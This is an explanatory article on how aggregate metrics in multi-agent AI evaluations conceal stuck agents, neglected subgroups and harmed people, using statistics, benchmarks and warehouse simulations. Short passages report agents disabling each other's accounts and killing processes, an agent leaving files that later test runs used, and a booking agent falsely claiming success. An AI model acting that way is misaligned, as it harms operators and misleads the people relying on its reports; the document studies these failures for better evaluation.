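# How aggregate success metrics in multi-agent evaluations can conceal stuck or harmed subgroups

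## What an evaluation of many agents can count

An aggregate metric is one number that summarises a whole system or test set, such as a mean, a total or an overall success rate. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such numbers, including when many AI agents work side by side. The number can stay high, or even rise, while some agents make no progress or some people end up worse off. How much of this an evaluation can detect depends first on what the evaluator chose to count.

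### Agents and multi-agent systems

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal in a loop of planning a step, acting on its surroundings and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from other systems, so a language model that answers one prompt and stops does not qualify. Self-driving cars and chess engines also have such a loop. Most newer agents run on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, and use software to turn the model's output into actions such as editing a file or querying a database.

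A multi-agent system has more than one agent, and the agents can affect what the others do or know. They can do this through a shared folder, without exchanging messages. A fleet of robotaxis on the same streets is one example. Programmers also use such systems daily. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, runs several sub-agents at once on parts of one job, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, *CoAgent*, 2026). Outside coding, Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents on purpose. The agents tend to interact by accident, through a document or calendar that several of them edit.

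Evaluations of these systems often use two aggregate metrics, success rate and throughput. The success rate is the share of tasks that end correctly, regardless of how long they took. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the sum of the task scores divided by the number of tasks *N*, where a checker gives each task *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Throughput is the number of tasks that the whole system completes per unit of time, so it does not include tasks still waiting.

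Most public leaderboards for agents still rank systems by a single outcome score, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The tests behind these scores often predate multi-agent work. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reviews nine benchmarks used for multi-agent systems and finds that only two were designed to evaluate such systems. A score on any of the other seven doesn't show whether an agent got stuck along the way.

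### Runs, tasks, agents and people

A task is one job with defined inputs and a test for success. A run is one attempt at a task, from the start until the evaluator stops it. The trace is the record, in order, of an agent's messages, actions and results in that run. The trace may not match the actual outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that may end its trace by saying the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

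An evaluator can also count how many agents finished their tasks, or count people. These are either people the system serves, such as customers or patients, or bystanders, whom it affects even though they asked for nothing.

Suppose four delivery robots have 20 parcels to deliver during a one-hour shift in an office building. Three robots deliver six parcels each. The fourth stops outside a lift with the other two parcels and stays there. The 18 delivered parcels go to three people who ordered six each, and the two stranded parcels belong to two people who ordered one each. While making its deliveries, one of the first three robots knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist.

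| Unit | What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Parcels delivered, out of 20 | 90% |
| Agent | Robots that delivered their whole load, out of 4 | 75% |
| Person served | People who received everything they ordered, out of 5 | 60% |
| Run | Shifts in which every parcel arrived, out of 1 | 0% |
| Bystander | Visitors injured | 1 |

All of these figures are correct. The most likely headline figure, 90%, gives every parcel equal weight, so a person who ordered six parcels counts six times as much as a person who ordered one. The visitor ordered no parcel, so none of the percentages include them. The evaluation will not show the accident unless somebody keeps a separate record of injuries.

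A subgroup is a set of agents, tasks, runs or affected people that share a feature, such as the robots on one floor or the tasks in one programming language. In the office building, the people who placed a single order form a subgroup with a success rate of zero. Splitting results by subgroup differs from splitting them by the quality being measured. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of eight scores, including safety, robustness and efficiency, because a single score could hide a weakness in one of them. Only the fairness score is meant to compare groups.

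After settling on a unit, evaluators still have to choose how to score repeated runs. LLM output varies, so they run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent runs, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. A programmer who can keep the best of three drafts would use the first measure. Anthropic recommends the second where users need the agent to work every time.

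Lyu and colleagues recorded a case in which the result depends on whether an evaluation scores each agent or the system they share. Two LLM agents worked at the same time on a live computer cluster, where a faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to make a small trial copy of one of them, matching the version then in use. Agent A listed the services before the copy existed, so its repair missed the copy. Agent B read the version number before the repair, so it built the copy on the bad software. Both agents did as instructed and reported success, so a count by agent gives two out of two. But the cluster ended up with a faulty copy ready to receive real users, which could not have happened if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order.

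### Ways of being stuck

An agent is stuck when it makes no progress on an assigned task for longer than a stated limit. Progress means getting closer to finishing the task, which an agent can fail to do even while it sends messages and edits files for hours. The limit also matters, because a robot that has stood at a lift for 40 seconds is stuck under a 30-second limit but only slow under a one-minute limit. An agent can get stuck on its own, such as by retrying a broken tool. Computer scientists have names for three ways agents get stuck because of one another.

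In a deadlock, agents wait for one another in a circle, so none can proceed. The textbook case is the dining philosophers, a puzzle Edsger Dijkstra formalised in the 1960s. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they all wait for a neighbour to let go. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) put copies of one LLM in the five seats. When the copies acted simultaneously and without exchanging messages, 25% of runs deadlocked with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 90% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the copies took turns, neither model deadlocked in any run.

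The stated limit also affects these counts. Hasan and BusiReddyGari limited every run to 30 timesteps and recorded a deadlock if any philosopher had not eaten enough by then. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 60% deadlock rate in the turn-taking version because its copies kept choosing to wait during long standoffs. Those agents were stuck, but not necessarily in a circle where each was waiting for the next.

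In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress, as when two robots in an aisle repeatedly back away to let each other pass. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes this from deadlock because the agents stay active and keep reacting to each other. Lyu and colleagues give a numerical example. Agent A must set *x* to half of *y*, agent B must set *y* to half of *x*, and each is notified whenever the other writes. Both numbers start at 8. A sets *x* to 4, B sets *y* to 2, A corrects *x* to 1, B corrects *y* to 0.5, and the corrections never stop. If A had finished before B began, two steps would have been enough.

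Starvation occurs when one agent or task waits indefinitely while the system serves others. The DPBench game could produce it because, when two philosophers reach for the same fork at once, the one with the lower seat number gets it. Seat 5 sits between seats 4 and 1, so it loses every tie. If both neighbours always reach first for the fork they share with seat 5, that philosopher never eats, while the others keep eating. Starvation can therefore leave throughput unchanged, whereas a deadlock involving every agent reduces it to zero.

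Agents can also avoid deadlock without making progress. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) ran another version of the game. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only about one run in six, but its philosophers ate no meals in any of the 30 runs.

Real cases can be hard to label. When parallel agents at Anthropic tried to compile the Linux kernel, each of them hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, which comes close to a livelock. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents competed to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and flooded it with up to 30 requests a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The accepted requests could have been spread evenly across the agents, or a few agents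 could have made nearly all of them while the rest starved, and only a count for each agent could show which happened.

### Idle agents, unfinished tasks and injured people

Here, a person is harmed if the system leaves them worse off than they would be under a stated alternative, such as no deployment or the previous version. Whether someone counts as harmed can depend on which alternative is chosen. Someone who waits 20 minutes for a robot to bring a parcel is worse off than with no robot if the walk to the post room takes five minutes, but better off than under the previous version if last year's robot took 40.

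Harm to a person, an idle agent and an unfinished task are easy to confuse, but any of the three can occur without the others. An idle agent may only cost the operator money. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had twenty agents claim tasks through a shared file with locks, which stop two agents from taking the same task. The agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, so they spent most of their time waiting, and the twenty slowed to the throughput of two or three. The programming work continued, but the operator was paying for idle agents.

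An unfinished task may be about to succeed. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed recorded actions in which an agent asked a service to save a value and the service took a fraction of a second to do so. None of the 150 delayed cases counted as a success when scored at the moment the agent stopped, but all 150 did when scored after the service had finished.

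Agents that are active and keeping up with their work can still cause harm. The faulty copy on the computer cluster was a completed task, and it was dangerous to users because it was completed. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not know about one another at the start. They mistook one another for saboteurs and began to disable each other's accounts and kill each other's processes. Some runs ended only when all but one of the agents gave up. In that setting, an idle agent with an unfinished task did less damage than a persistent one.

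The harm a stuck agent does also depends on where it stops, since a robotaxi that stalls in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it, while a robot that waits in an empty corridor harms nobody. Deciding that only the total counts is a value judgement, which an operator can make more easily when the evaluation reports idle time, unfinished tasks and injuries separately.

### Interference

Much of what researchers know about failing subgroups comes from medicine, where one case usually has little effect on the next. If a program misreads one patient's X-ray, the next patient's diagnosis rarely changes. An evaluator can therefore usually score patients one at a time and add up the results, with exceptions such as infectious disease or a shortage of beds.

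Agents that share files, roads or queues affect one another's outcomes, which statisticians call interference. The amount of interference depends on the work. When Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, an agent that missed a flaw did not hinder the others' searches. Agents writing a computer game together interfered more, because they built on one another's code. In groups of 80 agents, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively in 12 hours but merged very few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of their changes, in several cases because the agents hardly touched one another's files.

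Agents can also interfere with each other without any visible conflict. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that open the same file, improve different parts of it and save. The later save overwrites the earlier agent's work, and neither agent receives an error message. A count of agents that finished their edit would be two out of two, even though one of the edits was lost.

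Separate runs can also interfere with each other if something from one run persists into the next. The UK AI Security Institute found that an agent in one of its tests had left instructions and files that later runs discovered and used. Casheekar and Tangirala reproduced the problem on a small scale, using pairs of runs. When both runs in a pair used the same service, a delayed write from the earlier run changed the later run's score in 150 of 200 pairs. When each run had its own storage, this happened in none of 200. The calculation of a 42% chance of three successes in a row is valid only if the runs are independent.

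Interference between agents also limits what tests of single agents can establish. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. When a diagnostic program does badly on one group of patients, the investigator can start with the program and that group's images. But a stuck agent may work perfectly when an engineer tests it alone, because it got stuck when another agent locked a file they both needed.

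## How averages, missing cases and compensation hide a failure

Even when an evaluator records every task correctly, the overall success rate can rise while one subgroup's results fall sharply, because larger subgroups count for more. Other failures don't show up in the rate because the evaluator never recorded them or because other agents compensated for them.

### Weighting

An overall success rate is a weighted average of the subgroups' rates. If subgroup *g* supplies a share *w<sub>g</sub>* of the tasks and succeeds on a fraction *r<sub>g</sub>* of them, the overall rate *R* is

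*R* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>*

where the *k* shares add up to 1. Suppose a company's support agents receive 1,000 requests, 40 of which need specialist knowledge, and the company tries two versions of the system on them.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist requests | 32 of 40 (80.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
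| Other requests | 918 of 960 (95.6%) | 955 of 960 (99.5%) |
| All requests | 950 of 1,000 (95.0%) | 960 of 1,000 (96.0%) |

Version B completes 27 fewer specialist requests than version A but 37 more of the others, so its overall completion rate is one percentage point higher. Specialist requests make up only 4% of the total, so the 67.5-point drop in their completion rate lowers the overall rate by just 2.7 points. Even if version B had failed every specialist request, its overall rate would have been 95.5%, still higher than version A's.

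Giving the two kinds of request equal weight would produce scores of 87.8% for version A and 56.0% for version B. Weighting by volume is suitable for predicting how many of the next 1,000 requests will succeed, provided the mix stays the same. Equal weights suit a company that has promised both kinds of customer the same service.

Public leaderboards also have to choose how to weight their tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 problems from 12 software repositories, and some repositories supply many more problems than others. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) recalculated the scores of 134 submissions with equal weight for each repository. Scores moved by up to 12 points, and a submission that solved 78.8% of the problems overtook two that tied at 79.2%. The new order at the top is weak evidence that one agent is better, since the differences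 are small enough to be sampling error. The 12-point shift is harder to attribute to sampling error, because it comes from reweighting the same results.

Huang also calculates how much the mix of tasks would have to change for one system to lose its lead over another. In the support example, versions A and B would tie if specialist requests made up 5.4% of the total instead of 4%. If the share among real customers were higher than 5.4%, a company that relied on the test set would choose the wrong version even by its own measure.

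### Simpson's paradox

In the support example, at least the ordinary requests went better. But a total can improve even when every subgroup gets worse, if the mix of subgroups changes. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The following invented figures are for a team of coding agents before and after an update.

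| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | 450 of 500 (90%) | 792 of 900 (88%) |
| Large features | 300 of 500 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All tasks | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 842 of 1,000 (84.2%) |

The agents got worse at both kinds of task, but small fixes, which are easier, grew from half of the work to nine-tenths. With the old mix, the updated agents would have scored 69%. If programmers stopped requesting large features because the agents kept failing at them, those failures raised the overall score.

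The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that the reversal can't happen when each subgroup makes up the same share of both sets of results, which random assignment achieves approximately in a large sample. An evaluator can also keep the shares equal by running both versions on the same tasks. Live deployments rarely allow this, because users decide what to ask for.

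Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, apply the name to what is really a weighting effect. They trained three small language models to show less gender bias, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including age and religion. Half of the questions gave too little information to answer, so the right choice was "unknown" or similar. Across all questions, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, but on the questions with too little information, accuracy for physical appearance fell in all three. The mix of questions was the same before and after training, so no reversal was possible. Instead, a larger gain on the other half outweighed the loss.

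*The most misleading statistics of all, thanks to Simpson's Paradox* (Hern, 2013) reports that the median weekly wage in the US, adjusted for inflation, rose by 0.9% between 2000 and 2013. Over the same years, it fell by 7.9% for high-school dropouts, 4.7% for high-school graduates, 7.6% for people with some college education and 1.2% for people with a degree. The overall median rose because the workforce contained many more people with degrees, who earn more. These figures don't mean that every worker lost money, since someone who took a degree could move from a lower-paid group to a higher-paid one. Subgroup figures can mislead in this way whenever members move between subgroups.

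Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, examined 71,677 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from six AI coding agents. Half came from OpenAI's Codex, which had a high acceptance rate and hardly ever included a line crediting a co-author. Across all six agents, project maintainers accepted 55.6% of the pull requests with such a line and 77.5% of those without one. When Codex was excluded, the pull requests with the line had the higher acceptance rate, by 23.7 percentage points.

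The results for co-authors were mixed when split by agent. Requests with the co-author line did much better for GitHub Copilot and Devin, but worse for Cursor and slightly worse for Codex. Copilot's advantage of 41.9 points arose because most of its requests without the line were drafts containing a single saved change. When Yu and colleagues compared only requests with several saved changes, within the same repositories, the advantage vanished. Splitting the data by agent had corrected one misleading figure but produced another for Copilot, which became clear only when the data were split further.

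### Tasks that never finish

Reweighting cannot recover a case that is missing from the data. Suppose one version of a system finishes all 100 of its tasks, in 20 minutes on average. The next version finishes 80 of them in 12 minutes on average and gets stuck on the other 20. The mean completion time falls because the 20 unfinished tasks have no completion time to include.

Censoring is the loss of information about cases that had not finished when measurement stopped. Medical researchers face it in every trial that ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival curves. For tasks, the curve shows the estimated share still unfinished after each length of time. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is

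*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*) over all completion times *t<sub>i</sub>* up to *t*

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tasks that finish at time *t<sub>i</sub>*, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number that were unfinished and still under observation just before it.

Suppose ten tasks start at different times. Four finish after 10 minutes, so the curve falls to 1 − 4/10, or 60%. Two others start late and have run for only 15 minutes when the evaluation ends, so they leave the calculation at that point without lowering the curve. Of the remaining four, two finish after 20 minutes, so the curve falls to 60% × (1 − 2/4), or 30%. The last two are still unfinished after an hour.

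The six finished tasks took about 13 minutes on average. The area under the curve up to one hour, called the restricted mean survival time, is 28 minutes. It estimates the average time a task stays open during its first hour, and it includes the stuck tasks. The curve also properly accounts for the two late starters, which an evaluator would otherwise have to drop or count as failures.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to runs of at most 20 steps, which an agent could end early by making a claim. Agents that never made one count as censored at step 20, and the area under the curve gives the average number of steps before a claim.

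Survival curves rely on the assumption that cases that drop out would have gone on like those that stay. This is reasonable for tasks that only started late, but if an operator cancels tasks that look hopeless and treats them as censored, the curve will be too optimistic. A single curve for the whole system is also an aggregate, so a stuck subgroup may need its own curve.

### Coordinated omission

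A system can also stop the evaluator from recording a failure. Engineers test a web service's speed with a load tester, a program that sends requests and times the replies. Many load testers wait for each reply before sending the next request, so they send no new requests while the service is stalled. Tene (2013) named this problem in *Coordinated Omission*. He argued that losing measurements at random does little harm, since an engineer could throw away three million of five million and get nearly the same result. But almost all the measurements missed during a stall would have shown slow replies.

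*How NOT to Measure Latency* (Tene, 2015) gives the example of a service that answers 100 requests a second, each in one millisecond, for 100 seconds and then freezes for 100 seconds. The tester records 10,000 replies of one millisecond and one reply of 100 seconds, so the mean is 10.9 milliseconds. If requests had kept arriving at the same rate, another 10,000 would have come in during the freeze and waited 50 seconds on average. The true mean is therefore about 25 seconds, more than 2,000 times the recorded one.

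The error can even rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose a second service slows down to five milliseconds instead of freezing. Its tester keeps sending requests and records 10,000 slower replies. The 99.99th percentile, the time within which 99.99% of the recorded replies arrived, is about five milliseconds for the slow service and one millisecond for the frozen one.

In the discussion below Tene's post, the programmer Vladimir Sitnikov pointed out that no waits are missing if the real system also has a single user who waits for each reply. Another participant, Martin Thompson, thought that filling in the missing waits would still understate the delays, because the extra requests would have slowed the service further. Both points are reasons to send test requests at the rate at which real ones arrive. Brooker (2025) complained in *Good Performance for Bad Days* that many benchmarks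 still use a fixed number of senders that wait for replies.

An evaluation undercounts long waits if it gives each agent a new task only after the agent finishes the last one. If an agent that normally takes two minutes per task gets stuck for an hour, the evaluation records one slow task. Users sending a task every two minutes would have sent 30 in that hour, and most of those tasks would have had a long wait.

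### Compensation by other agents

Suppose six agents share a service that can handle 60 calls a minute. Each gets ten calls a minute but could use more. If one agent gets stuck and stops calling, the other five use its capacity and get 12 each, so the throughput stays at 60. Robots competing for space at a warehouse intersection can compensate for one another in the same way. If the agents were the bottleneck, and none could make more than ten calls a minute, the throughput would fall to 50 and the operator would have a reason to investigate.

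Spare capacity can also hide a failure. Ten agents that can each complete 12 tasks an hour have a joint capacity of 120. If only 100 tasks arrive each hour, losing one agent reduces capacity to 108 but doesn't change throughput. Losing a second reduces capacity to 96, and throughput falls by 4%.

Engineers often build such compensation on purpose. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes how Google keeps its services fast when individual machines are slow. One technique is to send a request to a second machine if the first hasn't replied after a short delay, then use whichever answer arrives first. In a test that read 1,000 values stored across 100 servers, doing this after a ten-millisecond delay cut the 99.9th percentile of the total time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 and increased the number of requests by 2%. The improved figure accurately reflects faster answers for users,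 but it is a poor measure of any one machine's health.

Google's engineers dealt with that separately. When a machine becomes very slow, the system can stop relying on it but keep sending it copies of requests and timing the replies, so it can return to service when it recovers. This works only if other machines hold the same data. In the office building, no other robot could deliver the two parcels inside the robot that had stopped at the lift. The other three robots might have made up for the lost deliveries by carrying more of other people's parcels, but those two customers would still not have received theirs.

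### Relabelling

A success rate depends on what counts as a success and which cases are left out. Suppose a support system receives 1,000 requests. It solves 800, gives a wrong answer to 50, and hits the time limit on 100. In the other 50, the customer gives up and stops replying. The success rate is 80%. If the operator excludes the timeouts as technical faults, the rate rises to 88.9% (800 out of 900). If the operator also assumes that the customers who stopped replying were satisfied, it rises to 94.4% (850 out of 900).

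The excluded cases can be the ones that matter most, because evaluators often notice that an agent is stuck only when it reaches a time limit. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with the same user over many sessions, avoids this problem by reporting abnormal endings separately from completed runs. All 640 planned combinations of simulated user, model and setting ran to completion. In the default setting, 74 of 2,272 test sessions (about 3%) ended abnormally, for example because the agent made no progress or reached the step limit.

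Evaluators also have to label unfinished cases, and they can check how much the result depends on that label. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and smaller analysis of pull requests, counted the 6.9% that were still open as not accepted. Counted this way, requests with a co-author did worse by 26.0 points. Leaving out the open requests reduced the gap to 21.5 points, so requests with a co-author did worse either way.

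Many evaluations now use a language model to judge success, and its mistakes change which cases count as successes. In one set of web tasks, Huang found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini put the success rate 7.9 points higher than human experts did and ranked a different agent first. A simple automatic checker put the rate 8.6 points lower than the experts did.

Using several judges helps only if the rule for combining their verdicts is sound. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four AI judges tied two to two on 27% of conversations, and did so more often for one agent than for the other. Counting ties as successes exaggerated the gap between the two agents on retail tasks by 8.3 points, while counting them as failures reduced the error in the gap to only 0.5 points.

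### Selection by the total

A developer who repeatedly keeps the version that completes the most requests may end up with a system that neglects the cases that take longest. Suppose ten agents each work for an hour, giving 600 minutes in total. A specialist request takes 30 minutes and an ordinary one takes three. A version that completes ten specialist requests and 100 ordinary ones uses all 600 minutes and has a throughput of 110 requests per hour. A version that abandons specialist requests at once can complete 200 ordinary ones, if enough are waiting. A developer who selects by throughput will choose the second version, even without knowing why it is faster.

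The success rate gives less incentive to abandon cases that need many resources, since each one still counts as a failure. But version B in the support example would also have the higher success rate. Subtracting resource use from the score can strengthen the incentive, because a quick failure uses fewer resources than a long attempt.

Huang shows that the scoring rule can change both which system wins and how high the systems score. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first among four systems on success alone. OpenAI's o4-mini overtook it once the rule deducted about five percentage points for each dollar spent per run. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised the four systems' scores by 18 to 20 points. Finding out whether developers have selected for neglect would require comparing success on cheap and costly tasks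 over many successive versions.

### What percentiles reveal and what they miss

Percentiles are the usual remedy for a misleading mean. The 99th percentile of completion time is the time within which 99% of tasks finish, so it describes the slow end, or tail, of the distribution. Suppose the 40 specialist requests take two hours each and the other 960 take two minutes. The mean is under seven minutes, which describes neither group, while the 99th percentile is two hours.

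The 95th percentile, however, is still two minutes, because 96% of the requests are quick. A percentile does not show a failing subgroup that is smaller than the share of cases beyond the cut-off, no matter how badly that subgroup does. If only five of the 1,000 requests were slow, the 99th percentile would not show them either.

Delays that are rare for one component can affect most users of the whole system. Dean and Barroso imagine a server that usually replies in ten milliseconds but takes a second or more for one request in 100. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. With 2,000 servers, each slow only once in 10,000 requests, almost one user request in five is slow. The same calculation applies to a job that needs results from 100 sub-agents, if their delays are independent.

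Engineers also make mistakes when they combine percentiles. Tene takes 15 one-minute maximums, of which one is 601 and the rest are no more than eight. Their average is 42, which describes none of the minutes. He recommends always reporting the maximum as well. In the case of the five slow requests, the maximum would show that at least one was slow, but not how many. If a task never finishes, it has no completion time, so the true maximum is unknown.

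A percentile also doesn't identify who is waiting. If 2% of requests take two hours and the rest take two minutes, the 99th percentile is two hours whether every customer has an occasional slow request or the same 2% of customers have one every time. In the second case, if all customers make equally many requests, that 2% account for about 55% of the total waiting time. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone waits equally long, would be about 0.53 in that case, but low in the first case once each customer had made many requests.

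## Simulations in which high throughput left some agents waiting

A simulation records every agent's moves, so researchers can see how much each agent contributed to a high total. Warehouse robots are a natural example, because researchers usually judge the software that steers them by throughput.

### A busy crossing and a small loop

Robots in an automated warehouse carry shelves or parcels, and each robot gets a new destination as soon as it reaches its current one. Computer scientists call the task of steering them without collisions "lifelong multi-agent path finding". *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020) simulated up to 1,000 robots and aimed to maximise throughput, the number of destinations reached per timestep.

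Li and colleagues describe an intersection where many robots want to cross horizontally and only one wants to cross vertically. Throughput is highest if the horizontal robots always go first, but then the vertical robot never gets across. They say they chose throughput over a guarantee that every robot arrives. The intersection is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often robots got stranded in their simulations. For those, they report throughput and computing time.

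Stranding a robot may raise throughput only slightly. Suppose the vertical robot has to cross five lanes, each lane carries one robot across per timestep, and the vertical robot blocks each lane for one timestep. Over 1,000 timesteps, 5,000 robots get across if the vertical robot never crosses, compared with 4,996, including the vertical robot, if it crosses once. A planner that maximises the total will strand the robot for a gain of 0.08%.

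The planner has a safeguard against deadlock, but it also depends on a count over the whole fleet. The planner checks for collisions only a few timesteps ahead, so two robots can end up facing each other in a corridor, both waiting, because waiting scores better than a detour in a short plan. To prevent this, the planner counts the robots that a plan would bring closer to their destinations, and checks further ahead if there are too few. In most of the experiments the minimum was one robot, so a plan could pass even if every other robot stood still.

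In one test with 60 robots, Li and colleagues raised the minimum number that had to make progress to all 60. Throughput was 2.10, compared with 1.72 when the planner looked five timesteps ahead with no minimum, but each plan took five times as long to compute. Most of the gain probably came from looking further ahead, since a fixed look-ahead of ten timesteps reached 2.02 with no minimum.

Stranding a robot can also lower total throughput. *Transient Multi-Agent Path Finding for Lifelong Navigation in Dense Environments* (Morag, Gabay and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with two robots on a small loop, each shuttling between two points of its own. The usual kind of planner looks for a plan that ends with both robots at their destinations at the same time, so it treats robot 1's destination as blocked once robot 1 gets there and sends robot 2 round the loop to avoid it. Two timesteps later,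 robot 1 arrives and gets a new destination, and the planner turns robot 2 around. This repeats for as long as the simulation runs, so robot 2 keeps moving but never reaches its destination.

In 500 timesteps, robot 1 reached 250 destinations and robot 2 reached none. Morag and colleagues then used a planner that allows a robot to move on after it arrives. Robot 2 waited briefly for robot 1, then the two moved in step and reached 499 destinations in total. Robot 1 did about equally well with both planners, so robot 2 accounted for nearly all of the increase. An evaluator who saw only the first total, 250, could not tell whether one robot had reached every destination or each had reached 125.

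With a planner that looks only one timestep ahead, both robots stop face to face and throughput is zero, which any evaluator would notice. On standard test maps with destinations spread at random, the new planner had no significant advantage. But that comparison also used throughput, which would hardly change if a few of several hundred robots were going back and forth like robot 2.

### Ten thousand agents trained on throughput

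In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, Choe (2026) went further and reported what happened to individual agents. Choe trained a policy (a rule for choosing moves) by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward at each timestep was the total number of goals the agents had just completed. A small neural network scored every square of the map once per timestep, and each agent's next move depended on those scores and the direction of its goal.

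The training maps were small and held roughly a hundred agents. Choe then ran the policy with 10,000 agents on six larger maps: a warehouse, a parcel-sorting centre, parts of Berlin and Paris, and two maps with randomly placed obstacles. Choe ran eight test cases per map with each of three separately trained versions of the policy, which gives 240,000 agent records per map. Runs lasted 3,200 timesteps in the warehouse and sorting centre and 2,500 elsewhere.

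| Map | Mean tasks per agent | Fewest tasks | Agents that completed none | Longest stop, in timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 13.5 | 6 | 0 | 207 |
| Sorting centre | 14.1 | 6 | 0 | 252 |
| Random, 10% obstacles | 13.5 | 6 | 0 | 374 |
| Random, 20% obstacles | 11.9 | 0 | 0.001% | 2,234 |
| Berlin | 8.2 | 0 | 0.63% | 2,374 |
| Paris | 8.2 | 0 | 0.34% | 2,353 |

In the warehouse, the worst-served agent completed a little under half as many tasks as the average agent. In Berlin, about 63 in 10,000 agents completed nothing, and at least one agent stood still for 95% of the run.

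The policy nevertheless had the highest throughput of the ten methods tested on both city maps. In Berlin it averaged 33.0 completed goals per timestep, compared with 30.0 for the next best method. If the 63 agents that completed nothing had done as well as the average agent, the policy's throughput would have risen by only about 0.6%, to 33.2. Throughput varied more than that among the three trained versions, from 32.0 to 33.5, so nobody could have detected the stranded agents from the total. The per-agent figures cover only Choe's policy, so they don't show whether the other nine methods stranded more agents or fewer. They also can't show that training on throughput caused the problem.

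Most of the agents that completed no tasks kept moving. Their median longest stop was 32 timesteps in Berlin and 15 in Paris, compared with 10 and 9 for all agents. An alarm set to go off after, say, 100 timesteps without movement would have missed most of them, while counting each agent's completed tasks would have found them all.

An agent can also complete few tasks because its goals happen to be far apart. To allow for this, Choe calculated how many tasks each agent would have completed with no other agents on the map. In the warehouse, agents completed 94% of that number on average, and most of the variation in their task counts came from their goals. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.17 for both the actual and the unobstructed counts.

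In Berlin, agents completed 62% of the unobstructed number on average, and the coefficient of variation was 0.37 instead of 0.15. Delays were concentrated around goals in certain parts of the city maps, where Choe suspects the policy fails to resolve congestion. It would therefore make sense to report results separately for agents with goals in those areas. The training included no reward for fairness, which Choe leaves to future work.

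### Dining philosophers with nearly equal throughput

The total concealed individual agents in the warehouse examples, and in DPBench, the dining-philosophers benchmark, it can also conceal whole runs that failed. At each timestep, a philosopher can grab the left or right fork, release its forks or wait. It sees only the state of its own two forks, its record of meals and any messages. After each meal, it puts both forks down. In the standard prompt, the philosophers' goals are to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly.

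Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five LLMs, all older than today's leading models, and a baseline that picks actions at random. They ran each 20 or 30 times per condition and recorded the deadlock rate, the throughput in meals per timestep, a fairness score and, when philosophers exchanged messages, how often a philosopher did what it had announced. The fairness score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the meals, so it is 1 when everyone eats equally often and 0.2 when one of five philosophers eats everything. These are the results when five philosophers act simultaneously without messages.

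| Model | Runs | Deadlock rate | Meals per timestep | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0.446 | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 0.455 | 0.619 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 0.437 | 0.578 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0.271 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0.146 | 0.830 |
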